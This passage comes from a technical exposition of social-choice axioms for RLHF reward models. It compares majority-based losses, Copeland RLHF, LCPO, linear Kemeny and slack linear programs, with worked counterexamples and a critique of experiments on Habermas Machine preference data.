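The data remedies are most realistic when the voters are written principles and language models supply the labels. Every principle can then judge every pair at low cost, and developers can generate extra responses where the data is sparse. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the uniform-data result depends on control over how comparisons are sampled. They instead take the features and comparisons as given and let each candidate's reward deviate from the linear formula.

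## Is it enough to know what the majority prefers on each pair?

Knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair is enough to satisfy pairwise majority consistency (PMC). It is also enough for Pareto optimality (PO) if every response can receive any reward, but not if the reward is linear. This matters because an obvious way to repair BTL fitting is to penalise the reward model for disagreeing with majorities instead of individual voters, which requires only the majority's preference on each pair.

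### Counting majorities instead of votes

Ge and colleagues define the repaired loss as the sum of

ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

over all pairs in which more than half of the voters prefer a to b. The penalty ℓ can be cross-entropy, as before. Each pair now contributes one term, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous, and a tied pair contributes nothing.

This corrects both of the main earlier examples. In the five-voter profile, the loss is close to zero when the rewards follow the majority's order (a, b, c) with wide enough gaps. In the four-response example, large multiples of the majority voters' vector, (1, 4), also bring the loss close to zero.

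Theorem 3.6 of Ge and colleagues proves this observation in general. It assumes that ℓ never decreases and that ℓ(0) is above the lowest value ℓ can approach. We can set that lowest value to zero by subtracting a constant from ℓ. Suppose a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and let θ be a vector that produces it without ties.

- Multiplying θ by an ever larger number widens every gap in the direction the majority wants. Every term approaches zero, and so does the total loss.
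- Any other ranking reverses at least one pair. On that pair the reward of the majority's choice is no higher than the other reward, so the penalty is at least ℓ(0). For cross-entropy, this is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Therefore, no other ranking can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, so the rule must output the majority ranking. The proof does not require ℓ to be convex. It works because the loss no longer contains a penalty for the losing side of each vote. In ordinary BTL fitting, that penalty limits the length of θ.

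The guarantee depends on letting θ grow. In the four-response example, c' and c are so close together that their comparison has little influence when θ is short. If developers limit the length of θ to less than about 11.3, the vector with the lowest majority-based loss still puts c above c'. (The ordinary BTL fit has a length of about 0.39.) Penalizing large parameters or stopping training early can therefore bring the original error back. The fitted probabilities also stop being estimates of how many people prefer each response. At a length of 11.3, the model puts the chance that a beats b at 99.4%, although only two thirds of the voters prefer a.

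### Why free rewards avoid the problem

Xiao and colleagues propose the same loss, with cross-entropy as the penalty, for rewards that can take any value. They prove that it satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when every voter gives a complete ranking. They call the method Copeland RLHF because it ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats by a majority.

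The proof uses the same equation between predicted and observed wins that led to the Borda count. In the modified loss, each observed share becomes 1 if the candidate wins the pair and 0 if it loses, so each candidate's observed wins equal its Copeland score. If no pair is tied, the rest of the argument is unchanged. In the five-voter profile, a beats two opponents, b beats one and c beats none, which gives the order a, b, c.

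(When one candidate beats all the others, no finite optimum exists, and the result needs the same convention as with one label per pair. A penalty on the squared rewards also keeps the Copeland order, unlike the limit on θ in the linear case.)

Majorities alone are enough to guarantee PO, even though they do not show which preferences are unanimous. As in the Borda count, if every voter prefers a to b, then a gets a higher score. This is because a beats b and every candidate that b beats, so its Copeland score is at least one higher than b's, and the fit puts a above b.

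Developers would need several labels per pair to apply the method, and Xiao and colleagues name this requirement as its main limitation. With one label per pair, the modified loss equals the ordinary one, which explains their result that standard RLHF satisfies PMC on such data. The two losses respond differently to extra labels. An example is a large population with the preferences of the five-voter profile, in which randomly chosen people label each pair.

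| Labels per pair | Chance of a above b, majority label only |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 101 | 96% |

With the ordinary loss, extra labels lower this chance instead. Replacing the labels with their majority therefore makes extra labels useful for recovering the population's majority ranking.

Xiao and colleagues present their method as cleaner and more direct than the rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy both axioms, but this comparison leaves out the main difficulty. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, Ge and colleagues require a linear reward, while Xiao and colleagues place no restriction on the reward class. An unrestricted reward can always produce the Copeland order, but a linear one may be unable to.

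### A majority ranking that no linear reward can produce

Even if every voter's ranking is feasible, the ranking that majorities support may not be. Ge and colleagues show this with three features, three voters and seven candidates. Three candidates, p1, p2 and p3, each have a 1 on one feature and zeros elsewhere. Three more, n1, n2 and n3, have a −1 in place of the 1. The seventh, c*, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

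We can read the features as three qualities of a response. Each p candidate specializes in one quality, each n candidate is bad at one, and c* is moderately good at all three. The voters' vectors are (1, 2ε, ε), (2ε, 1, ε) and (2ε, ε, 1), with 0 < ε < 1/5. Each voter cares mostly about one quality, so each ranks the specialist in that quality first and c* second.

Every specialist therefore loses to c* by two votes to one. The other majorities are consistent too, and together they give the ranking

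c*, p1, p2, p3, n3, n2, n1.

A linear reward cannot put c* first. The reward of c* is a quarter of the sum of the three entries of θ, so it is at most three quarters of the absolute value of the largest entry in magnitude. If that entry is positive, the matching specialist's reward equals this absolute value, and if it is negative, the matching n candidate's does. So some candidate scores higher than c* unless θ is zero, in which case all seven tie. Geometrically, c* lies inside the solid whose corners are the other six candidates, and a linear function reaches its maximum over that solid at a corner.

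Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for such conflicts. The test uses the winner's feature vector minus the loser's for each majority preference. Some linear reward ranks every winner above the corresponding loser unless a weighted sum of these differences is zero, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Here, the sum is zero with weight 7 on each of the three differences between c* and a specialist and weight 1 on each of the three differences between c* and an n candidate. For any θ, the same weighted sum of reward gaps is also zero, so the gaps cannot all be positive.

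PMC therefore imposes no requirement on this profile, but a linear rule must still rank some candidate above c*. In the three-voter profile, PO allows that candidate to be any specialist, since each is one voter's favourite.

### Why every majority-only rule fails with linear rewards

A majority-only rule (C1 in the literature) produces the same output for any two profiles with the same majorities. The majority-based loss gives such a rule if developers break ties between optimal rankings by a fixed convention. If a majority-only rule satisfied PO, it would also satisfy PMC. Whenever a feasible majority ranking exists, the rule must produce the same output as it would if every voter submitted that ranking, and PO would then require the output to be that ranking.

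Theorem 3.7 of Ge and colleagues rules this out by showing that every majority-only rule that outputs a linear ranking violates PO on some profile. Their proof adds a fourth feature to the arrangement above. The four specialists, p1 to p4, are now at the positive unit vectors, and the four n candidates are at the negative ones. The ninth candidate, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). Its reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among the entries of θ, so again some candidate must rank above it.

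A simpler set of profiles than the published one completes the proof. Each of five voters ranks a favourite specialist first, c* second, and then the other three specialists in numerical order, followed by the n candidates in the reverse order of the specialists. In each profile, two specialists are the favourites of two voters each, one is the favourite of a single voter, and one is nobody's favourite. The following is one such profile in which p1 is nobody's favourite.

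| Voters | Parameter vector | Top five places |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) | p2, c*, p1, p3, p4 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 1, 0.1) | p3, c*, p1, p2, p4 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1) | p4, c*, p1, p2, p3 |

The vectors show that all these rankings are feasible. In each case the favourite has a reward of 1, c* has 0.32 and the next specialist has 0.3.

The majorities are the same whichever specialist we leave out. A voter prefers a specialist to c* only if that specialist is the voter's favourite, and no specialist is the favourite of more than two voters, so c* beats them all. p1 beats p2 because only voters whose favourite is p2 disagree, and the same holds for every other pair of specialists. The majorities among the n candidates are the reverse of these, and every voter ranks all the n candidates below c* and all the specialists.

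Any majority-only rule with a linear output must give the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking must place some candidate above c*. If that candidate is p1, all five voters prefer c* to it in the profile in the table above. If it is p2, p3 or p4, the same is true in the profile where that specialist is nobody's favourite. If it is an n candidate, the same is true in all four profiles. The rule therefore violates PO on at least one of them.

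Each profile is easy to handle on its own. For the profile in the table, the rule could output any voter's ranking, which respects every unanimous preference. But a ranking that works for one profile fails on another, and the majorities do not determine which profile the voters submitted. This construction would not work in the three-feature example, because if one specialist were nobody's favourite, one of the other two would be the favourite of at least three of the five voters and would beat c*.

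The majorities in the published proof contain a Condorcet cycle among the specialists: p1 beats p2, p2 beats p3, p3 beats p4, and p4 beats p1. In addition, p1 beats p3 and p2 beats p4. Ge and colleagues give a separate profile for each specialist, all with these majorities. In the one for p4, the voters rank the specialists as follows, with c* always in second place overall:

- two voters rank them p1, p2, p3, p4;
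- two voters rank them p2, p4, p1, p3;
- one voter ranks them p3, p4, p1, p2.

Nobody ranks p4 first, so everybody prefers c* to it. (Ge and colleagues remark that the proof uses a profile with an infeasible majority ranking. Because of the cycle, their nine-candidate profiles have no majority ranking at all. The remark does fit their seven-candidate example, and it fits the simpler profiles here, whose majorities contain no cycle.)

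The cross-entropy version of the repaired loss, when fitted to the published majorities, gives p1 and p2 a reward of about 2.78, p3 and p4 about 1.87, and c* about 1.86. This puts c* fifth, although it beats all eight other candidates. Because all four specialists rank above c*, the fit violates PO on all four published profiles. The violation is tiny for p3 and p4, but the gap is about 0.92 for p1 and p2. At β = 5, a fully optimised policy would multiply the odds of p1 against c* by about a hundred, even if every voter preferred c*.

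With free rewards, a rule that uses only majorities could put c* first, which respects the unanimous preferences in all the profiles at once. *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein, 2016) studies this classical setting. It proves that the candidates certain to be Pareto optimal when only the majorities are known are exactly those that no other candidate covers. The paper calls a candidate Pareto optimal if there is no other candidate that all voters prefer to it. A candidate x *covers* y if x beats y and every candidate that y beats, and every candidate that beats x also beats y.

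In the nine-candidate example, c* beats the eight other candidates and so covers them all. It is the only candidate certain to be Pareto optimal, but no linear reward can rank it first. If voters could submit any ranking, a single profile in which they all put c* first would show the conflict. Linear voters cannot rank c* first either, so the proof needs a different profile for each specialist.

The theorem is a worst-case result that depends on the features. If the nine candidates had eight features and were in general position, every ranking would be feasible, and the majority-based loss would reproduce the Copeland order and satisfy PO. When candidates far outnumber features, as they usually do, a linear rule needs some information beyond the majorities to guarantee PO. A list of the unanimous pairs is enough, and LCPO uses it to satisfy both axioms.

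## Which rules satisfy both axioms, and what do they cost?

LCPO (leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality) satisfies both axioms with linear rewards if some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. A modified Kemeny rule does too, but it is much harder to compute. A 2026 method doesn't require such a linear reward to exist, because it lets each candidate's reward depart from the linear formula, but its guarantee covers only the candidates in the training data.

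### Filling the ranking from the top

With free rewards, sorting candidates by their Copeland scores (the number of others each beats by a majority) satisfies both axioms. With linear rewards the sorted order may be infeasible, so Ge and colleagues fill the positions one at a time:

1. List every pair on which all voters agree.
2. Go through the candidates from the highest Copeland score down. For each, test whether some θ ranks it first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first candidate to pass takes the top position.
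3. Keep that position fixed and fill the next one in the same way, until every candidate has a place.

Each test uses the linear program described earlier to find a θ that gives every preference on a list a reward gap of at least 1. The list contains the unanimous preferences, the order of the candidates already placed, and a preference for the tested candidate over each other unplaced candidate. The candidate fails the test if no θ satisfies the whole list. Any positive number could replace 1, because multiplying θ by a positive constant scales every gap by that constant.

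The four responses are again a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c' = (−0.01, 0.005). Two voters rank them a, b, c', c, and one ranks them c', c, b, a. The Copeland scores are 3 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c' and 0 for c, and the only unanimous preference is for c' over c.

LCPO first checks whether a can come first. The lead of a over b is θ₁, so θ₁ must be at least 1. The lead of c' over c is −0.01θ₁ + 0.005θ₂, which must also be at least 1, so θ₂ must be at least 200 + 2θ₁. The vector (1, 202) meets both conditions and puts a well above c' and c, so LCPO ranks a first. The same vector allows b to come second and c' third, so LCPO outputs a, b, c', c, as both axioms require, whereas BTL fitting puts c' last.

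The tests matter more when the majority ranking is infeasible. In the earlier profile with three specialists, c* beats all six other candidates, but no linear reward can rank it first. LCPO therefore rejects c* for first place and chooses p1, which has the next highest score and passes the test. The final ranking is p1, c*, p2, p3, n3, n2, n1, which is one of the three ballots.

LCPO can also produce different rankings for the five-voter profiles with four specialists, even though these profiles all have the same majorities. It puts p1 first if at least one voter likes p1 best. When nobody does, every voter prefers c* to p1, so p1 fails the test and p2 comes first.

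### Why the guarantees hold

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO has four properties, assuming that every voter's ranking is feasible.

PO holds because every test includes the unanimous preferences. The procedure can also fill every position. Some candidate passes the first test because any voter's ranking respects all the unanimous preferences. After that, the θ found in each successful test produces a full ranking, and the next candidate in that ranking can take the next position.

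To show PMC, suppose a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. The Copeland scores then run from m − 1 down to 0 in that order. The ranking also respects every unanimous preference, so each candidate can be placed in turn.

A candidate that more than half of the voters rank first beats every other candidate head-to-head, and the rule tests it first. Any of those voters' ballots shows that a linear reward can rank it first, so the rule also satisfies majority consistency.

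The fourth property, *winner monotonicity*, concerns only first place. If a comes first and a voter then moves a up, a still comes first. The change can raise a's Copeland score but no other candidate's. It also removes no unanimous preference, because it could only remove one that ranked another candidate above a, and there were none since a came first. Any new unanimous preference ranks a above another candidate. Candidates that had outscored a but failed the test for first place therefore fail it again, and every admissible ranking with a on top remains admissible.

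LCPO needs at most m programs for the first position, m − 1 for the second and so on, for a total of at most m(m + 1)/2. That is 10 for four candidates and about two million for 2,000. An implementation can skip many of these programs because a single θ may determine several positions, as (1, 202) did above.

### Separability and the Kemeny rule

LCPO lacks *ranking separability*, which requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same complete ranking, the merged group produces it too. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates and enough features to make every ranking feasible, so that LCPO reduces to the ordinary Copeland rule. One group has five voters and the other has three, and both produce the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g if ties go to the earlier letter.

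In the larger group, four of the five voters prefer b to a. But b narrowly loses to f and g, so it scores 4, while a scores 5. In the smaller group, a beats everyone and b beats everyone except a. When the groups merge, b's clear wins over f and g in the smaller group outweigh its narrow losses in the larger one, and b still beats a. Its score rises to 6, while a's is 5, so b comes first. A company that collected feedback in two regions could get the same ranking from each region but a different one from the pooled data.

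The Kemeny rule avoids this problem. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, counting one each time a voter orders a pair the opposite way. The linear version considers only feasible rankings. Disagreements add up across groups, so a ranking that is best for both groups is also best for the merged group. PMC also holds, because a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair has the fewest possible disagreements. The theorem about convex losses doesn't apply to linear Kemeny, because its loss only counts reversed pairs.

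Even so, linear Kemeny can break PO. The counterexample has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters, and its core is a ring of inequalities:

θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁.

No θ satisfies all seven inequalities. The first determines only the order of candidates 1 and 2, and all six voters agree with it. Each of the other six determines the order of three pairs, and five of the six voters agree with it. Voters are unanimous on the remaining pairs, which do not contribute to the conflict.

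A linear reward cannot satisfy every inequality in the ring. If it violates the first, it contradicts six voters on one pair and one voter on each of the 18 other pairs, for a total of 24 disagreements. If it violates another, it contradicts five voters on three pairs and one voter on 15 pairs, for a total of 30. Linear Kemeny therefore puts candidate 2 first, although every voter ranks candidate 1 first. It overrides the unanimous preference because that preference concerns only one pair, much as BTL fitting overrides a rare comparison.

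Restricting the rule to rankings that respect unanimous preferences restores PO and keeps PMC, but it violates separability. In the example, all six ballots now tie at 30 disagreements. Suppose the tie goes to the first voter's ballot. A second group of three voters contains two copies of that ballot and one voter who ranks candidate 2 first, so it produces the same ranking. In the merged group, only eight of the nine voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, so the restriction no longer forces candidate 1 above candidate 2. A ranking that puts candidate 2 first wins with 32 disagreements against 34. Majority consistency fails too, since eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first.

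Ge and colleagues also consider *leximax plurality*, which fills the positions according to how many voters rank each candidate first. It uses no other information from the ballots, so two candidates that nobody ranks first get equal scores even if every voter prefers one to the other.

| Rule for linear rewards | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Ranking separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | no |
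| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes |

None of the four rules has all four properties, and the paper leaves open whether some other linear rule does. Kemeny rankings are also NP-hard to compute in general, and Ge and colleagues' method for the linear version takes exponential time.

### When voters' rankings are not feasible

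LCPO can run without assuming that every voter's ranking is feasible. One feasible ranking is enough, because it respects every unanimous preference, so the rule produces an output that satisfies PO and PMC. When some rankings are infeasible, however, majority consistency may be impossible. In the earlier caveat example, two of three voters might like the response with one caveat best, although no linear reward can put it first.

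If no θ respects all the unanimous preferences, as when everyone likes that response best, LCPO cannot fill even the first position. Large groups are rarely unanimous, so they impose few such constraints, but PO then protects few preferences. A small panel, such as three written principles, is unanimous on more pairs, so LCPO is more likely to have no solution. Nasipuri and colleagues object that developers cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

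### Adding slack to the linear reward

Their own method always returns an answer. It adds a separate correction, called *slack*, to each candidate's linear reward:

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c,

where x_c is the candidate's feature vector and ε_c its slack. With enough slack, any ranking is possible, so the aim is to use as little as possible. A single linear program minimises the sum of the absolute values of ε_c under two conditions:

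- for each preference on a list, the preferred candidate's reward must exceed the other's by at least a margin η;
- every entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the linear part.

The list contains the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as are compatible. A Condorcet cycle prevents it from including all the majority preferences, but dropping every one of them whenever a cycle appears would discard too much. In an example from the paper, a candidate with the single feature value 1.5 beats three others, at 0, 1 and 2, which form a cycle among themselves. No pair is unanimous, so dropping the majority preferences leaves no constraints. Both θ = 1 and θ = −1 then satisfy the program without slack, and neither puts the overall winner first.

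Nasipuri and colleagues instead order the candidates by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drop only the majority preferences that contradict this order. This breaks every cycle and, when no pair is tied, drops at most five times as many preferences as necessary. The method never drops a unanimous preference, because the preferred candidate always has fewer defeats, for the same reason that it has a higher Copeland score. A candidate that beats every other has no defeats, so it comes first and the method keeps all its wins.

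Any solution gives the training candidates rewards that satisfy PO, PMC and majority consistency. If one candidate beats all others, that candidate ranks first. This holds for every profile and every set of features, even when no linear reward can produce the majority ranking. In that case, PMC as defined for linear rules requires nothing.

### How much slack is enough

With θ = 0, slack alone can space m candidates η apart, half above zero and half below. This takes a total slack of η⌊m²/4⌋, so the optimum is never larger than that. Some profiles require at least half as much. For example, suppose all voters submit the same ranking, but the candidates lie so close together that no permitted θ can separate any two by more than η/2. Slack must then supply at least half of every gap.

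The required total can therefore grow with the square of the number of candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues keep it below a constant by shrinking η in proportion to 1/m². For 2,000 candidates and a margin of 0.00001, for example, the limit is 10. But a smaller η also shrinks the reward gaps the program guarantees, so a small total doesn't by itself mean the linear part is nearly right.

Positive slack also does not prove that the linear part fails. The program needs slack if and only if η exceeds the largest margin that a permitted θ can give to all listed preferences at once. In the four-response example, that margin is only about 0.005 because c' and c are close together. With η = 0.001, the program returns a purely linear reward that satisfies both axioms. With η = 0.01, it needs slack of 0.0051, even though its linear part, (0.01, 1), still ranks all four responses correctly.

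Developers can test whether any linear reward satisfies the whole list by looking, as before, for weights that make the feature differences between winners and losers cancel. If no such weights exist, some θ satisfies the list, and a small enough η brings the slack to zero.

### A one-dimensional example

Four candidates each have a single feature, with values −3 for c1, −2 for c2, −1 for c3 and 60 for c4. The only voter ranks them c3, c2, c4, c1, so every pairwise preference is unanimous. This ranking isn't feasible with only one feature. With η = 1, Nasipuri and colleagues obtain θ = −1/62, or about −0.016.

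| Candidate | Feature | Linear part | Slack | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| c2 | −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| c4 | 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| c1 | −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

The total slack is 3.032, below the limit of 4, and the final rewards follow the voter's ranking with gaps of exactly 1. The linear part alone ranks the candidates in the order c1, c2, c3, c4, which gets four of the six pairs wrong, while any positive θ would get only two wrong. The program's solution has a negative θ because c4 is so far from the other candidates that a tiny slope separates it from c2 by the full margin. The slack then corrects the order of the pairs that this slope reverses.

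Only candidates in the training data have a slack term ε. The reward for a response that the policy writes later is therefore the linear part alone, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that part. Nasipuri and colleagues accept that only θ can be deployed when candidates far outnumber features.

### Penalising errors of the linear part

They therefore propose a second program that adds a penalty when the linear part alone falls short. For each listed preference, the shortfall is the amount by which the linear reward gap misses η, or zero if it reaches η. The program minimises the total slack plus λ times the total shortfall. A larger λ puts more weight on the linear part and allows more slack. For any λ, the total slack stays below (η + Δ√d) · m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between two compared candidates and d is the number of features.

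The shortfall is a hinge loss on majority preferences. As λ grows, the program comes close to minimising the majority-based loss from the previous section, subject to a limit on the entries of θ.

For the one-dimensional example, Nasipuri and colleagues report that λ = 30 gives θ ≈ 0.0158 with a slack of 4.95, which would leave only two pairs in the wrong order. This does not follow from the program as they state it. Their first solution, θ = −1/62, has less slack (3.03) and a smaller total shortfall (5.10 against 6.89), so its objective is lower for every λ. That solution minimises both terms, but its linear part still leaves four pairs in the wrong order.

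A stricter version counts the pairs that miss the margin instead of adding up the shortfalls. The count never rises as λ grows, and it reaches its minimum once λ is large enough. In the example, this version switches to θ = 1 when λ exceeds about 30.5. The linear part then gets two pairs wrong, and the total slack is 64. Counting requires integer variables, which make the program too slow for large datasets, so the linear version uses the total shortfall instead, which again gives long comparisons extra influence.

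### Can the linear part replace LCPO?

Nasipuri and colleagues say their method loses nothing where LCPO applies. This is true of the reward with slack but not of the linear part. Both programs give every listed preference the same margin, whether it has unanimous support or a bare majority. When the majorities contain no cycle, the resulting θ depends only on the majorities, and no rule that uses only majorities and has a linear output can guarantee PO.

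The profile in which p1 is nobody's favourite shows the failure. For small η, the only optimum of the first program is θ = η(3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5), with a slack of 2.9η for c*. The slack puts c* first, as the majorities require, but the linear part alone gives c* a reward of 1.6η and p1 a reward of 3.5η, although all five voters prefer c* to p1. LCPO ranks c* above p1 on the same ballots. A developer could require the linear part to respect unanimous preferences, but the program would then have a solution only when some θ respects them all, which is the condition LCPO needs.

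### Computation and data compared with BTL training

BTL training minimises a smooth loss by taking gradient steps on small batches of comparisons, and the same procedure can train the whole language model beneath the linear head. LCPO and the slack programs treat the features as fixed, so they can only fit the head.

Of the two alternatives, the first slack program needs less computation. It is one program with d + 2m unknowns, or 8,000 for 4,000 features and 2,000 candidates. The second adds one unknown per listed preference. LCPO may require millions of programs, though each has only d unknowns. If the 2,000 candidates are four responses to each of 500 prompts and voters compare only responses to the same prompt, the slack program has at most 3,000 preferences to satisfy.

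LCPO is harder to apply to such data because it ranks all candidates in one list, including responses to different prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt are at (0, 0) and (0, −1), those to another are at (2, 0) and (1, 0), and a majority prefers the first response in each pair. The vector (1, 1) satisfies both majorities. But both winners have a Copeland score of 1. If the tie goes to (0, 0) and the second pair's preference isn't unanimous, LCPO puts (0, 0) above both responses to the other prompt, which forces θ₁ to be negative and reverses the second majority. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that voters rank all the candidates, but typical preference data don't include such rankings.

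Both alternatives also need several labels per pair to identify majorities, while BTL training can use just one. With one label per pair, every label counts as unanimous, and a single cycle leaves LCPO without an output. In the simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, LCPO satisfied PMC in all thirty runs once each pair had 100 comparisons.

### Responses that nobody compared

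Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. LCPO's guarantee covers none of these. In the four-response example, the vectors (1, 4) and (1, 3) both produce the required ranking a, b, c', c, so LCPO could return either after suitable scaling. If a new response is added at (0, 1.3), the majority voters value it at 5.2 and b at 5, while the minority voter values it at 0 and b at −1, so all three prefer it to b. The vector (1, 4) also ranks it above b, but (1, 3) ranks it below b, with scores of 3.9 and 4.

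BTL fitting has no general guarantee for new responses either, and on these votes it also ranks the new response below b. But it uses the size of each majority to determine the reward gaps, which LCPO does not determine. In the example, the vectors (1, 202) and (100, 400) both pass all of LCPO's tests, but a leads b by 1 under the first and by 100 under the second. With β = 0.01, a fully optimised policy would multiply the odds of a against b by 1.01 under the first and by 2.7 under the second. Developers who adopt LCPO would therefore need a separate way to choose among the vectors that produce its ranking, because the axioms concern only the order.

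## How often do fitted reward models break the axioms?

Nasipuri and colleagues made what seems to be the only published measurement on real people's rankings. Their linear BTL models, which were small and used fixed text features, reversed about 2% of unanimous preferences and 23% of other majority preferences. Nobody appears to have published such rates for a reward model fine-tuned from a language model, so it is unknown how often the reward models in use break the axioms.

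### Rankings from small juries

The data come from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model drafts statements that a group might agree on. According to PrefLib, an online library of preference data, the five participants in each group gave their opinions on a topic. The language model wrote four statements combining those opinions, the participants ranked them, and a voting rule called Schulze's method picked the winner. PrefLib holds 2,710 of these elections.

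Nasipuri and colleagues drew random samples of 500 elections containing 2,000 statements. A sentence encoder, a small network that turns text into numbers, converted each statement and its question into 768 features. The researchers fitted a linear BTL model and their two slack programs to the same rankings. They then discarded the slack and ranked the statements by the linear part. The table shows the average share of pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

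| Pairs | Linear BTL | Slack program | Slack program with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.91% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.59% | 1.39% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two above it, and its position between them implies that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Five people ranking at random would agree on one pair in sixteen. Four statements form six pairs, so 500 elections have at most 3,000 pairs. If there were 3,000, BTL fitting reversed about 525 of them, roughly one per election, and only about 17 of those were unanimous. The program with the penalty reversed about 42, of which three were unanimous.

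Nasipuri and colleagues report a "16.12% reduction" in violations. This is the percentage-point difference between 17.51% and 1.39%, and the relative reduction is 92%.

These rates count reversed pairs, not broken axioms. A single reversed unanimous pair violates Pareto optimality (PO), so the BTL fit violated it on a typical sample of 500 elections. Some linear reward could probably have avoided this, because the sample has about 760 unanimous pairs and the model has 768 weights, so some θ respects every unanimous preference unless the features are degenerate. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is harder to judge, because it applies only if some θ reproduces all the majorities, and none of the three methods found one.

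A model that could give each statement any reward would not have reversed any unanimous preference. Every participant ranked all four statements, so this model would have ranked the statements in each election by Borda count. Borda counts can contradict majorities, but probably not often enough to explain the 22.71%. If five voters ranked four statements at random, a model with unrestricted rewards would reverse about 6% of the majority preferences that are not unanimous and tie on another 10%. Much of the observed rate therefore seems to come from the linear restriction or from how the researchers fitted the model.

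BTL fitting reversed unanimous preferences about a tenth as often as other majority preferences, as one would expect from its loss. When two statements have equal rewards, the gradient of the loss with respect to their reward difference is five times as large for a 5–0 vote as for a 3–2 vote. The slack programs require the same margin for both votes.

### Does the comparison favour the slack programs?

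All the rates in the table are for the pairs used in fitting. Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on other elections, although each sample left 2,210 unused. The low rates of the slack programs are therefore hard to interpret, because a linear model with 768 weights can memorise many rankings. The differences among four statements span three dimensions, so 768 weights can reproduce any rankings of 256 elections, even random ones, if the features are in general position. Each sample had 500 elections, just under twice as many. Refitting the models to shuffled rankings would show how much of the 1.39% reflects memorisation, but the paper does not include this control.

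Further runs in the paper's appendix use principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The table compares BTL fitting with the penalised slack program on 500 elections.

| Features | Unanimous, BTL | Unanimous, slack | Other majority, BTL | Other majority, slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 30.20% | 26.61% |
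| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With 500 features or fewer, BTL fitting reverses fewer unanimous preferences than its rival. Its disadvantage on the other majority preferences is about three points at 150 features and 21 at 768. The large advantage in the headline result therefore appears only when the model has nearly enough weights to satisfy everything. (In smaller samples of 100 elections, the slack program does slightly better on unanimous pairs with 25, 50 or 75 features and slightly worse with 100.)

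The features that the reduction discards may matter more than their small variance suggests. Embeddings vary a great deal by topic, but topic cannot help a model order four statements that answer the same question. The useful differences may lie in the directions that the reduction drops first. Those directions also make it easier for the model to memorise, and only tests on unseen elections could distinguish memorising from learning useful differences.

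The slack programs also have an advantage because they work directly on the quantity being scored. The penalised version adds a penalty of θ for every listed preference it fails to meet, and the researchers score each method by how many preferences on the same list it reverses. BTL is instead fitted to the share of voters on each side. The natural competitor would have been the majority-based loss that Xiao and colleagues and Ge and colleagues studied, since it has the same target but uses ordinary training. The experiments include neither that loss nor LCPO.

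The BTL fit may have been poor. Nasipuri and colleagues used a general-purpose solver that stopped after at most 100 steps, and they restricted every entry of θ to between −1 and 1. They do not report how often the solver finished or whether the restriction affected the result. The average fit took 2,979 seconds, compared with 722 for the penalised slack program. Fitting a linear BTL model is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, which standard software normally solves in seconds at this size. The long running time is therefore weak evidence of how long BTL fitting takes, and it may be a sign of trouble with the solver.

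The restriction on θ affects the methods unequally. The slack programs require a reward gap of only 0.00001 on each listed pair. To predict the observed shares, a BTL model needs a gap of about 0.4 for a 3–2 vote and 1.4 for a 4–1 vote, and for a unanimous vote a larger gap always lowers the loss. If the statements lie close together, these gaps may require entries of θ well beyond 1. Hollender and Kraiczy's example showed that a limit on θ can make BTL fitting contradict even a single voter, so some of the reversals might disappear without the limit.

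None of the published rates show whether the mistakes affect the top of each ranking, the part that matters most for training a policy. A researcher could check this with PrefLib's elections by counting how often the statement the reward model scores highest is also the one the participants' votes selected.

### Simulated voters

Nasipuri and colleagues also varied the amount of disagreement in simulated profiles. They computed a reference ranking from random features and a random θ, then drew each voter's ranking from a Mallows model centered on it, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses. A dispersion parameter runs from 0, where every voter submits the reference ranking, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely.

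The main simulation had 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features, with 20 runs at each of 11 levels of dispersion. BTL fitting reversed considerably more preferences than either slack program, and the difference grew as voters disagreed more. The penalised program had the lowest reversal rates throughout, for both unanimous and other majority preferences. Here too, the researchers scored each method on the pairs used to fit it.

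The rates for unanimous pairs become unreliable at the high end of this range. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, but 11 voters who rank at random all agree on only about one of them, so a single reversal can move the rate for a run from 0% to 100%.

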